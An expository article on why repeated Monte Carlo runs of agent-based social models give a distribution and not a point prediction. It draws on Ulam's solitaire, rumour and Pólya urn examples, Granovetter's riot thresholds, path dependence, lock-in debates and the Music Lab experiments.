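# Monte Carlo simulation of social systems: why repeated runs give a distribution and not a point prediction

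## What a simulated society is and what one run tells you

Monte Carlo simulation estimates how likely different outcomes are by running a process many times with random numbers and counting the results. Social scientists use it on artificial societies, which are populations of simulated people with rules for meeting, talking, infecting or imitating one another. They run the program repeatedly from the same start. The runs usually end differently, so a single run shows only one of the many outcomes the rules allow. To forecast whether an epidemic will fill the hospitals, they therefore report how often each outcome occurred across the runs.

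### Solitaire and neutrons

The Monte Carlo method came out of nuclear weapons research. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos laboratory, played solitaire while convalescing in 1946 and wanted to know the chances of winning a game of Canfield. In a recollection published in Eckhardt (1987), Ulam says he spent a long time trying to work this out with combinatorics, then wondered whether it would be more practical to lay the cards out a hundred times and count the wins. He immediately thought of applying the idea to neutrons, using the fast computers then arriving, and took it to John von Neumann.

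Los Alamos had a problem that suited the Monte Carlo method. Haigh, Priestley and Rope explain in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* that physicists could fairly easily compute the probability that a neutron would split a nucleus, bounce, get stuck or escape in the next instant. But these events could follow one another in so many orders that nobody could calculate the overall result. In March 1947, von Neumann sent the physicist Robert Richtmyer a plan to follow individual neutrons instead. One random number would determine how far a neutron flew before colliding, another would determine what the collision did, and a fission would start new neutrons to follow. He estimated that ENIAC, an early electronic computer, would take about five hours to trace 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each. A team that included von Neumann, his wife Klara (who seems to have done most of the diagramming and coding)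 and Nicholas Metropolis ran the first such program on ENIAC in April 1948.

Metropolis named the method. In *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method* (1987), he traces the name to an uncle of Ulam's who borrowed money from relatives because he "just had to go to Monte Carlo". He also credits Enrico Fermi, who had used the same method in Rome in the early 1930s with a small mechanical adding machine but had published none of that work.

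Eckhardt compares each neutron history to a single game of solitaire. One game is too few to estimate the odds of winning at Canfield solitaire. The mistake of relying on a single run is easier to make with a simulated society, because the run produces a full story with dates, places and people.

### The parts of an agent-based model

Simulating a society takes a more elaborate model than simulating a neutron. Modellers usually use an agent-based model, which represents individuals (the agents) and their interactions by explicit rules and computes the combined result. Each agent has a state, such as its age, its job and whether it is infected. Rules determine what an agent does, given its own state and the states of the agents it meets. A schedule sets who acts when, often in time steps of a day or a week. The model also has a starting state and usually a map or social network that limits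 who can meet whom. In *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) ask modellers to document these parts in a fixed order, so that somebody else could in principle rebuild the model from the description.

Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, lists the typical features of such models: the agents differ from one another, nobody directs them from above, they interact mostly with neighbours, and they follow simple rules based on limited information. None of this strictly requires a computer, and Thomas Schelling did the early experiments for his 1971 segregation model without one.

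Models meant for policy can be large. Dammann's *Agent-Based Models as Etio-Prognostic Explanations* (2021) examines a model of the COVID-19 epidemic in France built by Hoertel and colleagues. It had 194 parameters, of which 140 described the French population, 33 its social contacts and 21 the virus. The team had no data for 22 of the contact parameters and made assumptions about them. They estimated two key unknowns, the risk of contamination and the share of undiagnosed cases, by fitting, which means choosing values so that the model reproduces data.

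The last component of the model is chance. No modeller knows which of a person's contacts on a given day will pass on the virus, so the program decides by drawing a random number. *Stochastic processes and reproducibility*, from the developers of AgentPy, a Python library for such models, explains that these numbers look random but are computed by a generator from a starting number, called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence every time.

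### Y = f(θ, ξ)

All of this fits in one line:

Y = f(θ, ξ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the inputs, meaning the parameter values and the starting state. The random draws are ξ (xi), and f is the program with all its rules. The outcome Y is the quantity the modeller records from each run, such as total deaths.

Zhu and Sudret (2022) formalize this in *Stochastic polynomial chaos expansions to emulate stochastic simulators*. In their treatment f is deterministic, so the same θ and ξ always return the same Y. Randomness enters because the modeller sets θ but leaves ξ to the random number generator. For a fixed θ, the outcome is therefore a random variable with a probability distribution. Each seed picks one ξ, so each run yields one value from that distribution. To see the distribution, the modeller has to repeat the run with the same θ and fresh seeds, then examine the resulting set of runs,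 the ensemble, as a whole.

Each run of a more detailed model still shows only one possible outcome. *High-dimensional reliability-based design optimization using stochastic emulators* (2026) gives the example of simulated earthquakes, where ξ often holds hundreds to thousands of random values and each new draw produces a different record of the ground shaking. The records are equally detailed, but each shows the shaking for only one draw of ξ.

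### Ten people and a rumour

You can work through the spread of a rumour among ten people by hand. The rules below are those of Maki and Thompson's 1973 model, as set out in *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour* (Duan and Ganesh, 2020). One person knows the rumour at the start. At each step, somebody who is spreading it calls another person at random. If that person hasn't heard it, they start spreading it too. If they have, the caller stops spreading it for good. The process ends when nobody is spreading the rumour. Models of this kind grew out of epidemic models. The main difference, according to *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (Ben-Ari, Lebensztayn and Santos, 2025), is that infected people recover independently of one another, whereas a spreader stops only on meeting someone who already knows the rumour.

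The people are numbered 0 to 9, and person 0 starts. The random draws can come from the "middle-square" generator, an early method that Metropolis describes. It squares a four-digit number, writes the result with eight digits, and keeps the middle four as the next number. Whoever has been spreading longest makes the calls, and the first digit of each new number determines who gets the call. A caller who draws their own number draws again.

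If the seed is 1947, its square is 03790809, so the first number is 7908 and person 0 tells person 7. The next two numbers are 5364 and 7724, so person 0 tells person 5, then calls person 7 again and stops. Person 7 tells person 6, then calls person 5 and stops. Person 5 tells persons 8 and 2, then calls person 7 and stops. Persons 6, 8 and 2 each call someone who already knows, so the rumour stops spreading after eleven calls. Six people have heard it, and persons 1, 3, 4 and 9 never will.

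A second run changes only the seed, to 1946. Person 0 tells 7, 9 and 8, then calls 9 again and stops. Person 7 tells 1, 4 and 3, then calls 0 and stops. Persons 9, 8 and 1 all happen to call person 0 (the generator tends to get stuck on small numbers, and modern software uses better generators). But person 4 tells 5 and 6. This time the rumour lasts seventeen calls and reaches nine people, everyone except person 2.

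Anyone with a calculator can repeat the two runs and get the same two endings. It is also easy to explain each ending afterwards, and to mistake luck for a personal quality in doing so. All ten people are identical in the model, so person 4 kept the story alive in the 1946 run, when others were giving up, only because of the digits drawn.

For a model this small, a short calculation gives the exact distribution of Y. When h people have heard the rumour, the next call reaches somebody new with probability (10 − h)/9. Everyone who hears it makes exactly one failed call, so the rumour dies when the number of failed calls reaches h. Adding up the probabilities of all the possible sequences gives this:

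| People who hear it | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 7.7% | 14.1% | 22.6% | 27.6% | 18.9% |

The run with seed 1946 ended in the most likely outcome, and the run with seed 1947 ended in one that has about a 1 in 13 chance. You can't tell from either run alone how likely its outcome was.

### A run, an average, a distribution and a scenario

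People often confuse a single run, the average over many runs, a point forecast and a predictive distribution. In the rumour example, one run ends with nine people having heard the rumour and another with six. The average over many runs is 8.0 people. If that average is reported alone as the prediction, it is a point forecast. It's a decent one, although exactly eight people hear the rumour in fewer than a quarter of runs. The predictive distribution is the whole table, which gives a probability for every possible ending. It shows that the rumour reaches half the group or fewer about 9% of the time, which matters to someone who needs the news to get round. That figure can't be worked out from the average or from either run.

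In a hand-written scenario, the writer chooses the events, perhaps because they seem plausible or make a useful warning. The result may look just like a run (person 0 tells person 7, who tells person 6, and so on), but there is no ξ to redraw and so no frequency for the story. Any probability has to come from the writer's judgement, which may be good but isn't a simulation result. A modeller who picks one run out of an ensemble because it reads well is partly writing a scenario too.

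*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work with language-model agents, which are simulated people whose decisions come from a large language model. To address this, it uses 30 runs with identical parameters and a different random seed for each (42 to 71).

In some models, one run is almost enough. *GEPOC ABM, Generic Population Concept* (2025) describes a population model with several million agents who hardly affect one another. Chance events in their individual lives largely cancel out, the relative spread shrinks with the square root of the number of agents, and five to ten runs are typically enough to estimate the average number of people of a given age and sex. In the rumour model, too, the share of people who never hear the rumour is almost always close to 20.3% when the population is very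 large, a result that Duan and Ganesh credit to Sudbury and then extend. A modeller can't assume that runs will agree this closely in a society where people copy each other, because early chance events may then change what happens later, which is called path dependence.

### Models without chance

The 20.3% comes from a deterministic equation with no ξ. If y is the share of people who never hear the rumour, then 2(1 − y) = −ln y, and solving this gives y ≈ 0.203 every time. The results of any deterministic model vary only when someone changes its inputs.

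Duan and Ganesh let k vary, where k is the number of failed calls a person makes before giving up. The equation becomes (k + 1)(1 − y) = −ln y, and the share of people who never hear the gossip falls from 20% when k is 1 to about 6% when k is 2 and 2% when k is 3. A forecaster who didn't know which k suited real gossips would have three answers, and the differences between them would reflect ignorance about k rather than chance.

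An agent-based model becomes deterministic in the same sense once the modeller fixes the seed. Modellers do this to compare different inputs under identical draws, a technique usually called common random numbers (*Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models*, 2020). *Ensure model's reproducibility*, from the modelling platform GAMA, warns that running agents in parallel to save time may destroy reproducibility.

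### Where the spread comes from

A forecast from a simulated society can be spread out for three reasons. Chance variation is the spread that remains between runs when the inputs and rules stay fixed. Input uncertainty is doubt about the starting state and the parameter values, such as the 22 contact parameters the French team had to assume. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the rules are right. For instance, gossips might stop the first time they call someone who already knows the rumor, or they might just lose interest with time, as patients recover from an illness.

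Chance variation is called aleatory uncertainty, and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. According to *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025), it can be difficult to tell from a model's outputs whether their variability comes from uncertain parameters or from the randomness inside the model. The rumour table contains only chance variation. Its 9% is exact for ten people who call at random and give up after one failure, but its accuracy for real people depends on how well those two assumptions describe them.

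## Why identical starting points lead to different outcomes

Chance variation can be very small when events don't affect one another. If you flip a fair coin 1,000 times, the share of heads will land between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(0.25/1,000), or 0.016. When members of a simulated society copy one another, outcomes can vary far more than this between runs. An urn with two balls in it shows why.

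### The Pólya urn

A Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another ball of the same colour. Each new ball can represent a customer who buys whatever one randomly chosen earlier customer bought. Social scientists often use the process as a rough model of increasing returns, where a choice becomes more likely the more often people make it.

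The social scientist Scott Page (2006) points out in a footnote to *Path Dependence* that the probability of a sequence of draws depends on how many reds and blues it contains, not on their order. The distribution of the final share of red balls follows from this. In four draws, the order red, red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is 1/20. The order blue, red, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20 because the numerators are the same numbers in a different order. Three reds can come in four orders, so their total probability is 4/20, or 1/5. Four reds can come in only one order, with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5, which is also 1/5.

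The same holds for any number of draws. Each particular order with k reds in n draws has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), which does not depend on k, so every count of reds from 0 to n is equally likely. As n grows, the distribution of the red share approaches a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.289. That is about 18 times the coin's, although the average is 0.5 in both cases. After 1,000 draws, the red share is between 47% and 53% in only about 6% of runs.

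The share of red balls settles down in each run. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, adding one more can't move the share by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But one run may settle at 63% red and another at 80%, and somebody who watched only one of them would see a stable share without seeing that other runs settle elsewhere.

### Forecasting from the tenth draw

Suppose the first ten draws give eight reds and two blues, so the urn now holds nine red balls and three blue. The forecast for the final red share should change a lot. Because all orders with the same counts are equally likely, the urn gives exactly the same probabilities as picking a number x uniformly between 0 and 1, then drawing every ball independently with probability x of red. For a given x, the chance of eight reds and two blues is proportional to x⁸(1 − x)². Scaled so that the area under it is 1, this curve is the Beta(9,3)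 distribution, which is the new forecast. Its mean is 9/12, or 0.75, and its standard deviation is 0.12. Blue still has about a 3% chance of ending up with the majority.

After 800 reds in 1,000 draws, the standard deviation of the long-run share of red balls falls to 0.013. A forecaster who kept running the model from the original two balls would still get 0.289, because those runs ignore the draws already observed. It is therefore better to restart the ensemble from the latest observed state.

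Nobody can tell from a single run whether it came from a Pólya urn or from independent draws that favoured red all along. If 75% of customers own the red product, they may like red better, or a few early buyers may have happened to pick it and later buyers followed them. Both explanations fit the sales record equally well, but they make very different predictions about what would happen if the market started again.

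### Urns with stronger feedback

In a Pólya urn, the share of red balls can settle at any value. Many markets instead end up with one dominant product. To explain how that could happen by accident, the economist Brian Arthur modelled people choosing between technologies that each get better as more people adopt them, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

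*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews a version of the urn that replaces Pólya's rule with a function π(x), the probability that the next ball is red when the red share is x. With n balls in the urn, the next one changes the red share by (π(x) − x)/(n + 1) on average. In the Pólya urn, π(x) equals x, so the average change is zero.

If each new customer asks three earlier customers what they bought and follows the majority, the probability of buying red is π(x) = 3x² − 2x³, where x is red's current share. When 60% of customers own red, the next one buys red with probability 65%. At 75%, the probability is 84%. The expected change in red's share is zero only where π(x) = x, which happens at 0, ½ and 1. The midpoint is unstable because a small lead for either product tends to grow. With an unlimited supply of customers, one product takes the whole market with probability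 1. From an even start, each product wins half the time, so the distribution of final shares has two peaks, and no run ends at the average share of 50%.

Early customers have a large influence on which product wins, because the step size shrinks as n grows. Arthur concluded that "random" historical events could lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the most efficient. Knowing supply and demand wouldn't be enough to predict the winner, and ordinary taxes or subsidies wouldn't easily dislodge it. In a closing passage quoted on the blog Snarkmarket, he adds that market shares may be impossible to predict with any certainty if they depend on events "beneath the resolution of an observer's model". He also advises caution about explaining a winner by its innate superiority. (The Music Lab experiment later looked for this kind of luck among real people choosing songs.)

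### A riot that depends on one person

Outcomes can also diverge without any random numbers. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

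In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, so the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and a "demented troublemaker" in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

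If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If nobody is rioting at first, the riot stops growing at the lowest r where F(r) = r. The formula has no random term ξ, so a crowd with the same thresholds always produces a riot of the same size.

Chance determines who is in each crowd. Granovetter supposes a city where 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and where crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, so nobody riots. Another 14% contain exactly one such person but nobody with threshold 1, so only that person riots. Just over half of all crowds therefore end with at most one rioter, although the city has the same mix of thresholds as the crowd in which everybody riots. Two such cities could have quite different histories of rioting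 even if a survey could detect no difference between them.

Granovetter's results are just as sensitive when the thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. A small error in estimating people's thresholds could therefore make a forecast wrong about almost everyone in the crowd.

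In Granovetter's model, someone with a threshold of 30 never joins a riot when 29 others have joined and always does when 30 have. Real people are less exact, and this affects the outcome. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave people a probability of rioting that rises smoothly around the threshold, and let them stop after joining. They tested both versions at the critical point, with 100 random crowds of 100 people. With exact thresholds, nearly everyone joined in a quarter of the crowds and the riot failed to spread in the rest, so participation had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. When individuals acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, every crowd moved toward full participation, and the standard deviation fell to nearly zero within 25 steps. This happened because someone would join too early by accident and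 fill the gap that had been holding everyone else back.

Crowds of ten stayed hard to predict because they had bigger gaps between thresholds and fewer people joining by chance to fill them. In some more reluctant populations, where riots reliably failed under exact thresholds, the extra randomness made the outcome less certain because an accidental instigator would occasionally start a riot. It's hard to guess whether more randomness in individual behaviour will widen or narrow the spread of outcomes for the whole group, so the modeller has to run the simulation to find out.

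### Chance, starting conditions and order

People tend to say "history matters" about all of these examples, but Page tries to distinguish them in his essay. Coin flips are independent, so earlier flips don't affect later ones. Sensitivity to starting conditions belongs to deterministic systems, where a tiny difference at the start produces a large difference later, but a rerun from an identical start gives the same result. Granovetter's crowd with exact thresholds is such a system. In a path-dependent process, early random events change the odds of later events but don't determine them.

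Page then asks whether the order of events matters or only the totals. Only the totals matter in the Pólya urn, so if you know it holds nine red balls and three blue, learning the order in which they were added doesn't help you predict later draws. Page calls this "phat" dependence (an anagram of "path") and keeps the term "path dependence" for processes where order can matter. One example is an urn that gains one ball after the first draw, two after the second, four after the third and so on, always in the colour drawn. Starting from one ball of each colour, drawing red then blue leaves two red balls and three blue, while drawing blue then red leaves three red and two blue.

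Strictly, a process is path dependent only if the order of past events affects its outcome, not just their totals. Most writers ignore this distinction and use the term more loosely, with the Pólya urn as the standard example. A modeller can restart a simulation from its current totals if only those matter, but also needs the sequence of events if order matters. Bednar and Page (2018) argue in *When Order Affects Performance* that order can matter for political institutions, because people carry behaviour they learned under earlier institutions into new ones.

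A more important distinction for forecasting is whether history affects only what happens next year or also where things end up. In Page's "balancing" urn, you draw a ball, return it and add one of the opposite colour. Every draw depends on earlier draws, but a surplus of red makes blue more likely to be added, so the share of each colour always returns to one half. Page's real-life example is Early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns holding a seat in Parliament. Who held the seat depended on who had held it before, but in the long run each man held it about equally often.

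All four urn-like processes can start from one red ball and one blue, and the spread of their outcomes differs enormously:

| Process | How each new ball gets its colour | Where the red share settles | Standard deviation after 1,000 new balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Balancing urn | Opposite of one random ball | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| Pólya urn | Same as one random ball | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.289 |
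| Arthur's majority rule | Majority of three random balls | 0 or 1 | Approaches 0.5 |

The balancing urn is even more predictable than the coin. Feedback that works against the current leader corrects accidents instead of just diluting them.

### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic if a single, sufficiently long run visits the possible states in the same proportions as a large set of runs does. Page gives three conditions that guarantee this: a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some chance of getting from any state to any other. There is then only one long-run distribution, and every run ends up sampling from it, wherever it began.

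Macy and Evtushenko's crowd meets these conditions because everybody always has some chance of joining or leaving. Granovetter's does not, because once the riot has stalled at one person, it stays there. In his 1983 working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which became his article, Arthur describes increasing returns as non-ergodic, meaning that small events "are not always averaged away".

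In an ergodic system, long-run averages agree between runs, but the state on a particular day can still vary widely from one run to another. Page notes that some systems have so many states that they take too long to reach equilibrium for it to be useful as a prediction.

Modellers also misjudge when the long run has begun. In *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*, Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2020) distinguish the initial transient, when the starting state still affects the averages, from the steady state that may follow. They re-examined a published simulation of a prediction market whose long-run outcome Bottazzi and Giachini had already worked out mathematically. The original modellers had misjudged the length of the transient and so reported the wrong number of traders surviving in the long run. Vandin and colleagues recommend testing for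 ergodicity before averaging over time, since a model that isn't ergodic may have no single steady state to measure.

Runs can agree for other reasons too. The rumour model isn't ergodic, because a rumour that has died out can't start again, yet in a very large population about 20% of people miss the rumour in almost every run. Runs of a Pólya urn also stay close together if it starts with many balls. With 100 of each colour, the final share of each colour has a standard deviation of only 0.035, because no early draw can shift it far. Or one option may have a much bigger advantage. Electric cars outsold petrol cars at first, and both became more attractive as they spread. But petrol was easy to carry to farms in a mostly rural America, and Page suspects that petrol would win almost every time in a million reruns of that history.

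### Places that come out alike in every run

Each run of a model of a growing city produces a map, and some of the map may be predictable even when the rest isn't. In *Path dependence and the validation of agent-based spatial models of land use*, Brown, Page and colleagues (2005) proposed separating the two by running the model at least 30 times and counting how often each location is developed. Locations developed in more than 90% of runs, or in fewer than 10%, form the invariant region. The rest form the variant region, where the result depends on the run.

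One model puts residents and service centres, such as shops, on a grid of 101 by 101 cells. Each new resident looks at a random sample of cells and moves to the best one, judging by scenery, distance to services and how built-up the neighbourhood is. Shops then open near recent arrivals, so early residents attract shops, which attract more residents.

The team then picked one run of the model, treated its map as the true history, and tried to predict it with other runs of the same model. Because the rules were exactly right, any failure had to come from chance and feedback. With a town centre already in place and residents who liked neighbours, the average run put 82% of development in the right cells. Another version started with no centre and had two equally attractive areas in opposite parts of the map. Settlement usually grew in one or the other, so a run that filled the wrong area missed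 almost everything. Average accuracy fell to 22%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. The runs still agreed on about 8,100 cells that would stay empty, and 96% of those cells were empty in the run treated as history.

A model with a false rule can also score better than the correct model. In a further experiment, the true history happened to fill the north-western area. The correct model placed 35% of development correctly on average. Brown and colleagues then added a made-up attraction to the western edge, as if there were a lakeshore there, and accuracy rose to 64%. The false rule built a chance feature of one history into the model. A planner who trusted this model because of its higher score would expect people to head west next time as well, and would be misled about any policy that depended on their reasons for moving.

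Results on real data were more mixed. Starting from the 1978 map of Washtenaw County, Michigan, the average run correctly placed only about 14% of new development up to 1995, though this was more than three times the share random placement would have. The cells the model marked as reliably empty were right 95% of the time, but most of the county was empty anyway. In the variant region, the model did worse than random placement. Path dependence can't fully explain that, and Brown and colleagues suspected that they had left out something that matters to real settlers, such as soil quality or whether owners were willing to sell.

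They also see an opportunity in path dependence. If a town could grow in either of two directions, a small early intervention, such as the placement of a road, might tip it towards the better one. *A Temporal Variant-Invariant Validation Approach for Agent-based Models of Landscape Dynamics* extends their method to cover when land changes use as well as where.

### Does lock-in last?

Arthur's theory became famous through stories about inferior products that beat better ones. IIASA, the Austrian research institute where he worked on the theory, presents the QWERTY keyboard as an inefficient layout that dominates anyway, and VHS as the videotape format that beat a technically better rival, Beta. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute both stories. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that the evidence for a better keyboard was weak, and they later pointed out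 that VHS tapes could record for longer, which customers cared about.

Liebowitz and Margolis's general objection is that damaging lock-in gives somebody an incentive to end it. Such lock-in requires people to stay with an inferior option when a better one is available and worth the cost of switching. Somebody could then make money by organising the switch, so they expect these cases to be rare and short-lived. History may also determine which of several equally good options people adopt, which does no harm, or lead them to something that turns out badly for reasons nobody could have known. Nobody could have corrected either outcome as a mistake at the time. In an encyclopedia entry hosted by FindLaw, the challenge to economists is whether they lose anything important by ignoring the sequence of events.

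Switching to a different outcome can be very hard to organise. The entry on *Path Dependence* in EH.net's encyclopedia of economic history gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when connecting lines use it too, so a company that converts alone cuts itself off from its neighbours, even if all of them would gain by converting together. Pierson (2000) argues that in politics, some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse once a government has taken them. The profit motive helps less there, because no entrepreneur can buy out an electoral system and replace it.

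Page accepts part of the criticism. He argues, using the petrol car as his example, that increasing returns alone don't produce path dependence. It matters more whether choosing one thing makes the alternatives less attractive. In his keyboard example, if people were happy to own two typewriters with different layouts, both layouts would eventually spread to everyone, whichever sold first. Early sales do affect the outcome, because someone who has learned one layout has little use for another.

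The argument about efficiency matters only partly to a forecaster, because even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right that lock-in to an inferior option is rare, runs could still end in different places that are about equally good. Where one option is clearly better, however, their objection does point to a weakness in the urn models. No ball ever leaves the urn, so customers can't change their minds. If agents can switch at a cost, runs that diverged early may converge again, and the forecast will be narrower. The switching cost then becomes one of the most important numbers in the model, and the modeller should estimate it from evidence instead of leaving it infinite.

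## Experiments that ran real groups of people in parallel

A modeller can restart a simulation as often as they like, but history happens only once. The sales record of a hit song can't show whether it would be a hit again, any more than one run of a Pólya urn can. To observe several histories of the same market, researchers have to recruit several crowds, offer them the same choices and keep them apart. A few teams have done this online, where they can reach thousands of people. (Others have since tried the design with language-model agents in place of people.)

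### Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, a website where 14,341 people, most of them young Americans, could listen to 48 songs and download any they liked. The songs came from a random sample of bands on a music-hosting site, excluding any that toured widely or had many fans online. A student-radio DJ and a music editor checked the list and recognised none of the bands.

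Each visitor picked a song from a menu, heard it, rated it and could then download it. The site randomly assigned a fifth of visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every download count started at zero, and visitors didn't know that other worlds existed.

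The team ran this design twice, with different people. The grid experiment showed each visitor the songs in a grid, in random order. In the chart experiment, the eight worlds listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. About 700 people joined each world, and about 1,400 joined each independent condition. The chart strongly affected which songs people tried. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the grid worlds and almost 50% in the chart worlds.

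### Measuring the difference between worlds

Salganik and colleagues define a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share between two worlds:

uᵢ = average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

Here mᵢⱼ is song i's share of all downloads in world j. If a song took 2%, 3% and 5% of downloads in three worlds, the pairs of worlds would differ by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and the song's unpredictability would be the average, 2 points. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. The unpredictability of the whole market, U, is the average of this value over the 48 songs.

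The independent condition had only one group, but its members didn't affect one another, so the team could split it at random into two halves of about 700 and compare those. They repeated the split 1,000 times. They also measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share and approaches 1 when one song takes everything. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the values of U, and Salganik and Watts give the Gini coefficients:

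| Experiment | U, choosing alone | U, seeing counts | Gini, choosing alone | Gini, seeing counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Chart | 0.4 points | 1.3 points | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The average song had a share of only 2.1%, so a typical gap of 1.3 points between worlds is large. Even without copying, chance would make the share of a song with 2% of about 800 downloads differ by roughly half a point between two groups, which is about the gap found among people who chose alone. The rest of the spread came from letting people see the download counts.

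In both experiments, the difference between people who saw counts and people who didn't was statistically significant. The evidence that stronger influence adds more unpredictability is weaker. U was about 50% higher in the chart worlds than in the grid worlds, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The team also recruited from different parts of the same teen website for the two experiments, and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%. They doubt this had much effect.

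### Good songs and lucky songs

Salganik and colleagues measure a song's quality by its popularity in the independent condition. This is a narrow definition of quality, but it shows what the same kind of audience likes when people can't copy each other. The best songs rarely did badly, the worst rarely did well, and the others could end up almost anywhere. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, because a good song could do fairly well or dominate the market. The middling songs varied most in rank.

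Salganik and Watts measured how much knowing the audience's tastes would help a forecaster. They added up the errors in predicted market share over all 48 songs. In the chart worlds, predicting an equal share for every song gave a total error of 0.77. Predicting the shares from the independent condition reduced this to 0.65, an improvement of only 16%. Some of the remaining error was predictable, because the top songs regularly got further ahead when listeners saw download counts than when they chose independently. A forecaster who allowed for that could do better.

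Each song's average rank over the eight worlds was much more stable than its rank in any one world. Salganik and Watts found that these averages had a correlation of 0.93 between the grid and chart experiments, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The ensemble therefore gave a reliable ranking of the songs' prospects, although a participant in one world would have seen only that world's chart.

### A different audience and a false chart

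In 2005, the researchers repeated the chart experiment with 2,930 people, who were older and more international than the original participants. They had enough people for only two influence worlds and one independent condition, so they could measure each song's unpredictability under influence only from the difference between those two worlds. Success was again more unequal and less predictable when people could see the counts. Overall unpredictability (U) was lower than in the original chart worlds, perhaps because each person listened to about twice as many songs and was less likely to miss a good one.

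The new audience liked different songs. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight original chart worlds, but it came fifth and sixth in the new ones. Salganik and Watts then used a world from one audience to predict a world from the other. In one direction, the prediction was 2% better than guessing equal shares for all songs, and in the other it was 3% worse. They call the result purely suggestive, but it is a reason for caution about using a hit in one country to forecast a hit in another.

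*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) used an experiment with 12,207 participants to test whether false popularity could become real. After a start-up period in two of the worlds, the researchers reversed the chart, so that the most popular song appeared last with the lowest download count and the least popular appeared first with the highest. For most songs, the false popularity then began to become real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded less music overall.

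### Does early luck wear off?

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019) argues that popularity usually moves back towards quality. For a worse option to stay ahead, newcomers must choose it at least as often as earlier people did (π(x) ≥ x in the notation of the urn models). Suppose 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but 95% of the first arrivals happen to pick it. If newcomers settle halfway between their own taste and what they see, only 55% of them choose A. The next people see a smaller lead and choose A even less often, so its share drifts back towards 15%.

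The drift can be very slow. Let w be the weight people give to popularity and q the share who would choose A on their own, so that π(x) = (1 − w)q + wx. After n choices, the average step in an urn is (π(x) − x)/(n + 1), so the gap between x and q shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1 − w). With w at 0.5, as in the example, the gap halves each time the number of choices quadruples. With w at 0.9, the number of choices must grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap. With w at 1, people copy exactly as in Pólya's urn, and the gap doesn't close on average. Even if the spread in a forecast would eventually disappear, it may therefore last longer than the market.

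Van de Rijt looked for this drift towards quality in the Music Lab data by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and comparing the song ranking in each half with the ranking in the independent condition. In the grid worlds, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 expected from a sample of independent downloads of the same size. In the chart worlds, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, below the 0.75 expected from independent downloads. Fifteen of the 16 worlds moved towards quality. In the exception, a chart world, a song that did poorly elsewhere beat the song that ranked first in the other seven chart worlds.

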